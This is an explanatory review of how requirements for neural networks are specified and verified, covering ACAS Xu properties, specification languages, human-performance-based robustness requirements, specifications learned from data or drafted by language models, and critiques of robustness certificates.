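In ACAS Xu, Ξ could be the ranges and scores of Property 3. Φ would be the rule that the system never gives "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and Ψ would be that the aircraft do not collide. An engineer deriving a specification starts with Ψ, finds a Φ that is sufficient for it, and then looks for a Ξ that is sufficient for Φ, but the verifier proves only Ξ(f).

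Katz and colleagues did not prove that the advisories prevent collisions. Property 3 alone could not establish this, because it rules out "clear of conflict" but permits a turn towards the intruder. Other researchers had identified regions where no collision can occur under a table-based controller of the same family, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining that work with their own.

The step from Ξ to Φ is also harder than it looks, because requirements are about the world and properties are about numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. In their example, the Yes-or-No input from earlier, specifications commonly allow every value between 0 and 1. Ξ then covers more than Φ requires, so a proof of Ξ still implies Φ, but a counterexample to Ξ may involve an input that cannot occur.

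The opposite error is more dangerous, and the ranges for ACAS Xu include an example. The networks measure angles from −π to π, so both −π and π represent a heading exactly opposite to the ownship's. Property 3 covers headings from 3.10 to π but omits those from −π to −3.10. It therefore applies to an intruder flying almost straight at the ownship if the intruder's heading deviates slightly to one side, but not if it deviates to the other. Even at the stated distances and speeds, a proof of Ξ therefore does not establish the English sentence. The property could have included both ranges, since VNN-LIB allows conditions joined by "or", and Property 6 has two separate ranges for the intruder's direction.

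### What Vehicle and CAISAR let an author write

Ideally, an author would state Φ and have a compiler produce Ξ. A VNN-LIB file contains only Ξ. In the specification language Vehicle, once the author has declared the network and named its inputs, Property 3 could look like this:

```
directlyAhead x =
  1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! direction <= 0.06

movingTowards x =
  x ! intruderHeading >= 3.10 and
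  x ! ownSpeed >= 980 and
  x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

property3 = forall x .
  validInput x and directlyAhead x and movingTowards x =>
    not (advises clearOfConflict x)
```

The last definition is close to the English sentence, and the author does not have to convert it by hand into a search for a counterexample. The numbers appear under the phrases they are meant to capture, so an engineer who knows the system can dispute them without reading a verifier's input file. Writing the property this way would not add the missing headings, but someone would be more likely to notice that they were absent.

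Vehicle also lets the author include the embedding and unembedding functions in the specification. If a network expects every input on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the author can write the requirement in feet and leave the conversion to the compiler. Kessler and colleagues used Vehicle for the drone's network, but CORA did not support rescaling inputs, so they had to build the conversion into the network as extra layers.

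Vehicle can pass a result on to Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, where engineers can prove further properties of the surrounding program and connect all three lemmas. The compiler can also turn the same specification into a training objective, which reduces the risk that developers train for one property and verify another. The compiler checks the dimensions of inputs and outputs before verification starts.

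CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for program verification. Its specifications can refer to several networks and load data sets directly, so an author can require a property to hold around every image in a file without copying the images into the specification. Vehicle can also load data sets, but it works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, which can also have several verifiers work together. Vehicle is the only existing tool that Cordeiro and colleagues list as addressing the embedding gap.

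Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has narrowed the difference and, as Ladner and colleagues explain, also supports non-linear operations. But a verifier may not be able to handle every property that the language can express. Most benchmarks give each input its own fixed range, whereas the drone's properties compare its height with its horizontal position, and Kessler and colleagues warn that not every verifier in the competition can handle such comparisons.

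### Few inputs, and then a camera

The approach has worked best where inputs are few and have a physical meaning. Cofer proposes that aviation begin with networks that take a small number of well-defined sensor values, each with a minimum and a maximum, and he excludes images. Such networks often replace something that already works. The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table, the surrogate model replaced a simulation, and the drone's network learned from a conventional controller. Requirements are therefore easiest to derive in applications that, as Cofer observes, do not strictly need machine learning and use it mainly to save memory or computing time.

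When the input comes from a camera, the derivation fails because nobody has a formula for the embedding function e. For ACAS Xu, e turns an intruder's distance into one number on a known scale. For a pedestrian detector, it would have to describe how a person at a certain distance produces thousands of brightness values, in any clothing, posture, light and weather. No range for any single pixel corresponds to "a pedestrian is ahead", so the engineer can write Φ in plain words but cannot work out Ξ.

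Supporters of the approach have a reply. Engineers can specify a camera component by what the rest of the system needs from it, even if they cannot describe the images. Suppose the braking controller from earlier no longer receives the true distance b but an estimate b̂ from a camera network. Its command is now

y = ReLU(2a − b̂).

The requirement is still that y be at least 0.4 when a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true distance is between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst case is a = 0.4, where 0.8 − b̂ must be at least 0.4, so the estimate b̂ must be at most 0.4 whenever the true distance is in that range. The engineers also wanted y to be at most 0.1 when a is at most 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. The worst case is then a = 0.1, where 0.2 − b̂ must be at most 0.1, so b̂ must be at least 0.1 whenever the distance is at least 0.8.

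These limits are assumptions about the camera network under which the whole controller meets its requirements. In the terms of the three lemmas, they are a Φ derived from Ψ and s, and engineers can work them out before training the network. They are also more lenient than a general accuracy requirement. At a true distance of 0.3, the estimate may be up to 0.1 too high or any amount too low. At 0.8, it may be 0.7 too low. Local robustness cannot express this difference because it treats errors in both directions alike and does not refer to the true distance.

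The derived assumption provides an output condition, but a verifier also needs an input region. That region would be the set of all images the camera could record when an obstacle is at a distance between 0.1 and 0.3, and it is as hard to define as before. Developers can test the assumption on labelled photographs, but this only estimates how often it holds and does not prove it. They could also describe scenes in a script and render them as images, so that the region becomes a range of scenes. Cofer raises this idea as a way to measure how complete a training set is. A proof over rendered scenes would apply to the road only to the extent that the rendered images resemble what the camera records.

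Another option is to check the assumption while the system runs. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a separate program assessed the plans of a collision-avoidance network and could switch to a conventional backup planner. A car could likewise compare the camera's estimate with a radar reading and brake if the two differ by too much. The guarantee would then depend on the radar and the backup, and the camera network would need no certificate of its own. But this works only where a second sensor can measure the same quantity. Radar can measure the distance to an obstacle but may not reveal whether the obstacle is a pedestrian.

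## The view that human performance should set the requirement

Most people can recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, even through light fog or frost. Supporters of this view alter photographs, measure how much alteration people tolerate, and require the model to tolerate as much. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's. Their reason is that vision models automate tasks people normally perform, such as driving, so the models should perform at least as well as people.

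*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier version of the idea, which involved no participants and relied on a formula that estimates whether a person could see a change. The researchers added noise to a street photograph at a level the formula rated invisible. The object detector YOLO v4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had previously missed. But the formula also rated noise with a variance of 0.067 as invisible in that photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, which most people would notice at once. In 2022 the researchers tested people as well.

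### From a hazard checklist to eight alterations

The method starts with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which lighting, weather, objects, the camera or the software can cause a computer-vision system to fail. Hu and colleagues dropped the entries that no change to a single image can represent, such as those about timing, and kept 954. They then reviewed 50 image alterations from two software libraries and found that 45 matched a hazard and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. To avoid testing the same hazard twice, they reduced the 31 to eight. Defocus blur, for example, represents a camera that is out of focus.

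Each alteration therefore has a reason to be in the specification, which a change of 1/255 to every pixel usually lacks. However, the checklist does not show that the alterations are realistic. Software adds the frost to a photograph, and the result may not look like frost on a real lens.

### Measuring visible change

The strength setting of an alteration is a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide it. Pixel distance has a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues therefore measure visible change, Δv, with two existing image-quality scores:

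Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image;

Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original image remains, where 1 means perfect quality. The other score is used to determine whether the change is visible. One photograph of a car has a Δv of 0.507 after a change in brightness and 0.985 after defocus blur.

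### Finding the point where people do worse

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". For each alteration, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered images from ImageNet, and five people judged every image. This produced 80,000 answers, half of them about original images. A second experiment applied four of the alterations to CIFAR-10 images.

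The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a binomial test, which compares a success rate with a reference value, to find the limit t_c, where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. A second limit, t_p, marks where people begin to give altered images a different answer from their originals significantly more often.

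| Alteration | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
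| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People tolerate blur up to a Δv of 0.98 but colour jitter only up to 0.48. These limits would be similar if Δv measured how hard an image is for people, so each kind of alteration needs its own data.

The limits hardly depend on which photographs the researchers sampled. They repeated the estimate with two random subsets of 60 per cent of the images, and the resulting curves were statistically indistinguishable from the curve for the full set.

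The requirement depends on the size of the experiment, because a larger sample reveals smaller drops in human accuracy. Suppose people recognise 95 per cent of the originals. With 250 answers in an interval, their accuracy has to fall by about 2.3 percentage points for the test to detect it. With 2,500 answers, a fall of 0.7 points is enough. The larger experiment would tend to find the drop earlier and so produce a more lenient requirement for the model, even though human eyesight is the same in both.

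### The two requirements

The last step writes the limits into the specification. Let m be a model's accuracy against the correct labels, and s the share of image pairs for which it gives the altered image the same answer as the original. The general requirements are:

- **Correctness-preservation:** m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images).
- **Prediction-preservation:** s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε).

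For frost, the first means that a model must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to a Δv of 0.84 as on the originals. The second means that, with frost up to a Δv of 0.91, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the frost is barely visible, a level defined by the small number ε. The researchers use barely visible frost as the reference, rather than no frost, because a model always agrees with itself on two identical images, which would set the standard at 100 per cent. Engineers can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled photographs.

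These are weaker than the specifications in earlier sections, which begin "for every input". They concern averages, so a model can meet them and still fail on a frosted photograph that everyone recognises. An average over the whole range can also hide a sharp fall in performance near the limit.

Both requirements also compare the model's results on altered images with its own results on the originals, so human performance determines how much frost the model must handle but not how often it must be right. Hu and colleagues illustrate correctness-preservation with three photographs, of which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, gets only one right. After the brightness changes it is still right a third of the time, so it satisfies the requirement.

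In a follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared models directly with people. They tested 7,718 participants on 14 alterations with 16 object categories, and plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for each model. A model's score is the fraction of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of alteration. Under Gaussian noise, none of 21 models scored 1 for accuracy, and three did for consistency.

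### What the tests of 13 models found

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers on the car task. They drew 200 batches of 50 images, altered the images at random within the human limits and averaged the results. None of the classifiers met the requirement with the 95 per cent confidence needed to comply.

That result is less informative than it seems. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50 was 0.45 percentage points less accurate than on the original images, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, but it was 1.45 points. With the same uncertainty, ResNet50 could pass only by being a full point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals. That was impossible, because it already classified 99.53 per cent of the originals correctly. Larger batches would have reduced the standard deviation, and with it the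 improvement needed to pass.

The size of the shortfalls is more informative. The ImageNet models lost between about 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy, and the predictions of several stayed the same slightly more often than required. The CIFAR-10 models did much worse. The accuracy of one, RLAT, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent under changes in contrast.

The tests also revealed failures missed by the usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply each alteration at five preset strengths. On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT ranks first of seven models for JPEG compression, with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but over the range that people tolerate it came fifth, with 94.4 per cent. Shen and colleagues later found that preset strengths can mislead because they cover too little of the Δv scale. ImageNet-C covers only 56 per cent of it for Gaussian blur and 33 per cent for motion blur.

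Other examples are less convincing. Hu and colleagues report that a model called RLATAugMixNoJSD came second for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for consistency, giving the same answer before and after compression for only 93.65 per cent of images. It was right on 99.42 per cent of the original images and 96.59 per cent of the compressed ones. With only two possible answers, it must have given the same answer for at least 96 per cent of the pairs. The 93.65 per cent figure can be correct only if it counts changes between finer categories, such as from cat to dog, or comes from different images. They also cite a model that ranks first for accuracy under Gaussian noise and fifth of six for consistency, but its consistency is within 0.12 points of the best model's, which is too small a difference to support a ranking.

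### What a proof would require

All these results are statistical estimates. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that testing can show a model breaks such a requirement, but that only formal verification could prove that it meets one.

No verifier could prove the 2022 requirements as they stand, because they are averages over a distribution of photographs that nobody can write down. The researchers would first have to replace them with a stricter property of individual photographs. For a photograph x and an alteration T with strength c, it could read:

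for every c, if Δv(x, T(x, c)) ≤ t_p, then f(T(x, c)) = f(x).

The formula for Δv is too complicated for most verifiers, but engineers could convert the limit into ordinary bounds beforehand. Suppose the alteration adds the same amount c to every pixel, and a search finds that Δv stays within the limit for one photograph when c is between −0.3 and 0.4. Engineers could then build the brightness change into the network as an extra layer, much as Kessler and colleagues did with unit conversions for the drone. The verifier would have to consider only c, though over a wide range. The proof would cover the stated interval, but that interval might not match the human limit exactly because the search can try only some values of c.

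Random noise is harder, because it changes every pixel separately and has no largest possible value. A proof would have to exclude extreme noise or show only that the model is right with a certain probability. Even for brightness, each certificate would cover only one photograph, so any claim about the photographs a car will take in the future would still rest on sampling.

### Finding objects as well as naming them

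A driving system must find the cars in a scene as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to object detection by splitting the task in two. A detector first draws a box around an object (localisation) and then names what is in the box (classification). Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is the product of the precision of the two steps:

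precision(detection) = precision(localisation) × precision(classification, given the box).

Participants did localisation and classification separately, for frost and brightness, so the researchers could set limits for each. Overall precision is the product of the two scores, so if neither falls when frost is added, overall precision cannot fall either. A detector that meets both requirements therefore also meets the requirement for the whole task, up to the smaller of the two human limits. But a detector can meet the requirement for the whole task without meeting both of the others. If localisation falls from 0.80 to 0.76 while classification rises from 0.50 to 0.55, overall precision rises from 0.40 to 0.42 although the detector has become worse at finding objects.

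Separate scores for localisation and classification can also show developers what to improve. Two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39 for finding people, but they differed in how far they met the requirements, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The researchers also reuse the human data for segmentation, in which a model outlines each object, and estimate that this can save a third of the experiment time. They leave formal verification to future work.

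Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, accounts for the pedestrians it misses, while precision does not. According to the supplement *Reliability Requirements*, the researchers estimate a human limit for each measure and use the smaller limit. They make these estimates at the balance of precision and recall for which they have the most human data, which may not be the balance a car maker would choose.

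Other studies of detectors do not set a limit based on human performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) train detectors on clear daytime scenes and measure how far their performance drops in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their figures allow comparisons between models, but a drop alone does not show whether a human driver could have seen through the same fog.

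### Where people are a poor yardstick

Human data apply only to the task, the kind of image and the alteration in the experiment. The limit for frost falls from 0.84 on ImageNet to 0.61 on the smaller, blurrier images of CIFAR-10, so a car maker could not simply adopt either figure for its own camera. Hu and colleagues reply that collecting the data takes little time. Five thousand answers at 200 milliseconds each require 1,000 seconds of viewing, compared with perhaps 600,000 seconds to label a training set, although the first figure leaves out the time people take to respond.

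Shen and colleagues found that people's results were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and also across five kinds of blur. One human experiment can therefore cover each group, which further reduces the number needed. The models still need a separate test for each kind, because heavy Gaussian noise affected them more than heavy uniform noise, a difference not found in people.

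The method does not cover every change to an image, because VIF suits changes such as noise, blur and brightness but not rotation or other geometric changes. In 2020 the researchers did not settle how to treat a change in a pedestrian's clothes or a shadow across part of an object.

Critics can also question whose performance should set the requirement. The experiments measured the average performance of online workers who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Hu and colleagues chose the short exposure to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver can look for longer and might recognise a car through thicker frost. No participant saw both versions of a photograph, so t_p reflects agreement between different people rather than whether any one person changed their mind.

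An average also hides how well the most skilled observers perform. In medicine, a limit based on the general public could exclude from the requirement noisy scans that any radiologist could read. The method does not require online workers, so researchers could recruit radiologists instead. But they would probably get fewer answers, and the test would then fail to detect small drops in the experts' performance and set the limit too high.

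For some tasks the model should do better than people. The three best models in Shen and colleagues' study were already more accurate than the average participant under Gaussian noise with a Δv above 0.85. A requirement that covers only the conditions people can handle sets no standard for a car in fog too dense for its driver to see through. Defenders can answer that Hu and colleagues proposed using human performance only to set minimum requirements, and that engineers can add others.

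Human performance cannot set the requirement where people lack the relevant skill. An engineer cannot tell by looking at the readings from an aircraft bearing how many hours it has left, so measuring human performance could not set a limit for the Collins Aerospace network. Its specification has to come from knowledge of how bearings wear or from records of bearings that have failed.

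## The view that specifications should be learned from data or drafted by language models

Supporters of this view argue that people cannot write enough good specifications by hand, so they want programs to extract them from data or from the trained model itself, and language models to draft them from written documents. Records of failed bearings, for example, contain information about wear that engineers may never have put into words. In *AutoSpec*, a study of automatic extraction, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested handwritten rules on a network that predicts mobile upload speed from the four previous measurements. The rules applied to only about 41 per cent of the recorded cases. For two other tasks, with 78 and 4,096 inputs, the experts could not write any rules.

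Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that verification needs a precise definition of the task, which machine learning tasks usually lack. They conclude that a program should learn the specification too. Jin and colleagues add that experts find their rules by observing how a system behaves, which is also a form of learning from data.

### Regions defined by neurons

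Local robustness already takes its input regions from data, but *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* argues that those regions are too small to cover new inputs. One MNIST test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the closest training image in the ℓ∞ norm. An adversarial example lies only 0.2 from that training image, so no certified region around the training image can include the test image. Geng and colleagues found that regions with a radius of 0.2 contain no MNIST test images.

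The proposed alternative defines the region by what happens inside the network. A ReLU neuron is "on" for an input if its output is positive and "off" if its output is 0. To find the region for the digit 1, the researchers:

1. run all training images of a 1 through the network and record which neurons are on and which are off;
2. choose a required level of agreement, such as 99 per cent;
3. keep every neuron that is on for at least 99 per cent of the images, or off for at least 99 per cent, and ignore the rest;
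4. define the region as all inputs that put every remaining neuron in its usual state.

This list of neurons and states is a neural activation pattern. The verifier then tries to prove:

for every input x, if x follows the pattern for the digit 1, then the network classifies x as a 1.

The braking controller's single ReLU is on whenever 2a > b. This condition describes three quarters of all possible inputs, a region with a sloping edge that no box can match. Larger networks combine hundreds of such conditions into irregular shapes. Geng and colleagues illustrate the advantage over boxes with the situations in which ACAS Xu advises a weak left turn during a head-on encounter. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of those situations, while a pattern learned from all of them covered 26.4 per cent.

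Lowering the required agreement makes the region smaller. More neurons then qualify for the pattern, and an input has to match all of them. The test set contains 1,135 images of a 1:

| Required agreement | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 99% | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | 0 |

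The verifier found counterexamples at 100 per cent agreement, but at 99 per cent it proved the property for every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. This proof covers 84 per cent of the unseen images of this digit. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1, but the ten patterns together cover 78 per cent of the test set. At the same level of agreement, the researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

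They then combined patterns with the usual perturbation radius. They chose images with known adversarial examples nearby and required a stable answer only for inputs within the radius that also followed the pattern. Six of seven MNIST images passed at a radius of 0.3, six times the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Three of seven CIFAR-10 images passed at 0.12, although each of those proofs ruled out only one wrong class. The network's adversarial examples still existed, so it was no more robust, but the specification no longer covered them because they did not follow the pattern.

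### Finding a shorter pattern

A pattern with fewer neurons imposes fewer conditions, so it covers more inputs. Geng and colleagues look for a minimal pattern, in which removing any neuron would make the property false. Their most thorough method removes one neuron at a time and reruns the verifier. If the property no longer holds, or the verifier reaches no result within five minutes, the method puts the neuron back.

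| Digit | Neurons in the original pattern | Neurons in the minimal pattern | Test images covered before | Test images covered after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 72% | 99% | 100 million times |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70% | 99% | 1 million times |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75% | 97% | 1 billion times |

The starting figure for the digit 1 is lower than the 84 per cent in the earlier paper, although both used 99 per cent agreement. On a small network that classifies breast tumours, minimal patterns raised coverage from about 81 to 95 per cent.

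The growth in coverage matters more than the growth in volume, which is less dramatic than it sounds. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so lengthening each side of a box by just under 3 per cent makes its volume a billion times larger. The volumes are also rough estimates, because Geng and colleagues measure a box around a central training image instead of the irregular region itself.

For the digit 0, the thorough method needed 751 runs of the verifier. Removing random groups of neurons reduced this to 33 runs and still covered 93 per cent of the test images. A third method generates adversarial examples and keeps the neurons whose states differ between those examples and the pattern. It needed 15 runs but covered only 81 per cent. Geng and colleagues also used this third method to estimate patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but no verifier could check them.

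### Boxes learned from data

AutoSpec, Jin and colleagues' program, trains a decision tree without examining the network's neurons. The tree sorts data through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual input variables, and each series of results defines a box of inputs. The output condition is the most common class in the box or, for numerical outputs, the interval within one standard deviation of the average. AutoSpec discards very wide intervals because almost any model would satisfy them.

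Suppose engineers record how hard six drivers brake at different distances from an obstacle:

| Distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The question that best separates these drivers is whether the distance is at most 0.5. Braking averages 0.8 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each. The result is two specifications:

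- if the distance is at most 0.5, braking must be between 0.72 and 0.88;
- if the distance is more than 0.5, braking must be between 0.02 and 0.18.

The first rule also applies at a distance of 0.4, where nobody recorded a driver. Both intervals are so narrow that a controller copying the six drivers exactly would break the rules in four of the six cases.

Jin and colleagues score specifications on new data. Suppose three more drivers, at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, brake at 0.85, 0.6 and 0.1. Only the first and third obey the rules. Precision, the share of covered cases that obey the rules, is two thirds. Recall compares the cases that obey the rules with those that no box covers. Every case here falls in a box, so recall is 100 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.8.

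In the table, the grid method divides each input's range into ten equal parts, and clustering groups similar inputs without considering their outputs.

| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload speed (4 inputs) | Handwritten rules | 89.6 | 38.9 | 54.2 |
| | Grid | 77.6 | 99.5 | 87.2 |
| | AutoSpec | 71.9 | 100.0 | 83.6 |
| Network intrusions (78 inputs) | Clustering | 89.0 | 99.0 | 93.7 |
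| | AutoSpec | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Radio beams (4,096 inputs) | Clustering | 38.1 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| | AutoSpec | 43.2 | 100.0 | 60.4 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that AutoSpec's F1 score for upload speed is about one and a half times that of the handwritten rules. But the handwritten rules are more often right where they apply, and the simple grid has the best F1 score. AutoSpec's recall is also less impressive than it looks, because the boxes of a decision tree cover the entire input space unless the program discards some. Its precision of 71.9 per cent means that more than a quarter of the real measurements break the learned rules, so a model that predicted every measurement perfectly would break them too. AutoSpec succeeds most clearly in detecting network intrusions, where 288 of about 798,000 cases contradicted the rules.

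AutoSpec also calculates a lower limit on the accuracy of each specification. With 50,000 data points, the true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured accuracy, at 95 per cent confidence. However, every point outside the box counts as correct. If a box contains 1 per cent of the data and its rule is wrong for half of those points, the specification is still 99.5 per cent accurate. The calculation also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone saw the data, whereas AutoSpec derives it from the same data.

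Even imperfect rules can expose a fault. Jin and colleagues verified a small neural network that predicts upload speeds against AutoSpec's rules, and found a case where it predicted a sharp fall after speeds had risen steadily. An engineer can recognise this as a mistake without trusting the rule.

### Certifying existing mistakes

Engineers normally judge a model by a standard that does not depend on it. An activation pattern consists of the model's own reactions, so critics can object that testing the model against it is circular. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to respond to the stripes of a crossing because most pedestrians in its training photographs are on crossings. The neurons that respond to stripes will be active for nearly all of those photographs and will become part of the pattern. A verifier may then prove that the detector outputs "pedestrian" for every image that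 follows the pattern. The proof could be sound even if those images include empty crossings and leave out people on country roads.

The search for minimal patterns makes this problem worse. It enlarges the region only as long as the proof succeeds, so the model is certain to meet the final specification. Engineers can use that specification to see where the model's answers are consistent, but not to detect that those answers are wrong.

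There is some evidence of such errors in MNIST. At 99 per cent agreement, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* shows similar images from the looser patterns, including one labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1, and argues that the labels are wrong. This is plausible for badly written digits, but the labels are the only independent standard in the experiment. If researchers overrule a label whenever it conflicts with a pattern, no evidence could show that the pattern is wrong.

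Learning from data instead of the model only partly solves the problem. If the three drivers closest to the obstacle had braked at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same calculation would require braking between 0.12 and 0.28. A controller that braked firmly would then fail. A network trained on those recordings would probably also brake too weakly, and it would pass verification because the specification contains the same mistake. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false specifications. They suggest keeping only those that are very likely to be correct, but a filter based on the same recordings would not remove a mistake that all the drivers made.

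Defenders can reply that a pattern is useful even if it doesn't define the digit 1, because an operator can check whether a new image follows a verified pattern and treat the prediction with more caution if it doesn't. In tests on VGG-19, the estimated patterns excluded every adversarial example that Geng and colleagues generated. They also excluded about 60 per cent of the training images in each class, so an operator would have to handle many false alarms.

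A better reply to the charge of circularity is to learn specifications from something experts already trust. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, a program that observes established algorithms and groups their common behaviours into specifications. Applying it to networks that choose video quality and control internet congestion revealed previously unknown weaknesses. For ACAS Xu, the original table of advisories could serve as the trusted source. Jin and colleagues object that new tasks may have no trusted algorithm to learn from. For example, nobody has a trusted conventional program for recognising pedestrians.

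### Drafts from written requirements

Written requirements are another source that does not depend on the model. A language model can translate them into a formal language, and much of the research uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule that a car must brake after detecting an obstacle becomes:

always (obstacle → eventually brake).

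*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested widely available language models with only a few examples in the prompt. The models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. They did well when a sentence clearly stated the condition, the response and the period it applied to. The study recommends that a person check complex requirements that contain an "if … then".

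More advanced models make few errors on some material. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluated translations of textbook mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Among the translations that Lean accepted as well formed, the researchers confirmed errors in 0.5 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and 1.4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. These are minimum figures, because people did not review the translations that an automatic check had passed, and that check misses about one error in six. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. Textbook statements are already exact, so the models would probably make more errors on a typical engineering document.

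These errors can be hard to notice. One statement was meant to count the different group structures, a kind of algebraic system, on a set of n elements. Lean silently compared all of them using one default multiplication, so the formal version gave a count of 1 for every n, which is already wrong for n = 4. The statement was well formed, and a reader would have needed to know about Lean's default to see the problem.

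Requirements in ordinary English can also be ambiguous, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguity among the main open problems. According to *LTLGuard* (2026), one evaluation counts a translation as correct only if it matches the expert's reading, even when the sentence allows another. A measured error rate can therefore include reasonable interpretations. In another case, no translation could have succeeded because the requirement read "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

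Other mistakes come from small differences between English and logic. Suppose a manual says that after a sensor fault the car must brake until the sensor recovers. A natural translation is:

always (fault → (brake until recovered)).

In LTL, "until" also requires the sensor to recover eventually. A car that brakes forever because its sensor never recovers would violate the formula, although it does what the manual requires. Engineers who read the formula as English would probably approve it.

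Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose treating every specification a language model drafts as a candidate to be checked. Their work is a research agenda, and they have not yet tested it as a whole. In their proposal, other programs check that the draft is well formed, consistent and physically possible. If a check fails, the language model receives the result and tries again. Engineers also compare the draft with evidence from tests and operation, and people review it. Each specification keeps a record of its source and assumptions, so that a reviewer can trace a formula back to the sentence it came from.

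These checks detect different mistakes. For example, Property 3 of ACAS Xu omits intruders whose heading deviates slightly to one side. A consistency check would miss this gap because the formula contains no contradiction. Engineers could find it by simulating an encounter and its mirror image, since the property would apply to only one of them. A reviewer might also find it.

Neither the checks nor the translation can supply numbers that the source document leaves out. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the conditions of use. A language model can suggest a distance in metres, but engineers would still need measurements or a hazard analysis to justify it.

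## The view that certificates mislead without an account of the application

People who rely on a certificate may expect more from it than it provides, even when engineers have written the specification carefully and proved that the model meets it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise certificates of local robustness for this reason. Researchers call their methods certified defences and present the results as guarantees, so a buyer will naturally assume that a certified model is secure. Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet provide security, and warn that it may amount to "security theater", because a company that trusts its certificates may see no need for other protection.

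They don't dispute the calculations behind the certificates. Their two theorems concern what a user can conclude from a correct one.

### A certified answer can be wrong

The first theorem shows that the certified radius only limits how close the nearest change of class can be, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. The class itself may be wrong, as in the earlier case of the pedestrian mistaken for a lamp post, and the theorem also allows for an input that someone has already tampered with. A user cannot tell from a certificate whether either has happened.

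Cullen and colleagues use a random variant of the classifier that answers "pedestrian" to everything. Suppose that on each run it gives this answer with a probability of 75 per cent and "cyclist" otherwise, whatever the image shows. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 then gives every image the answer "pedestrian" and the same certified radius:

R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) ≈ 0.34.

Every one of these certificates is correct, including those for pictures of empty roads.

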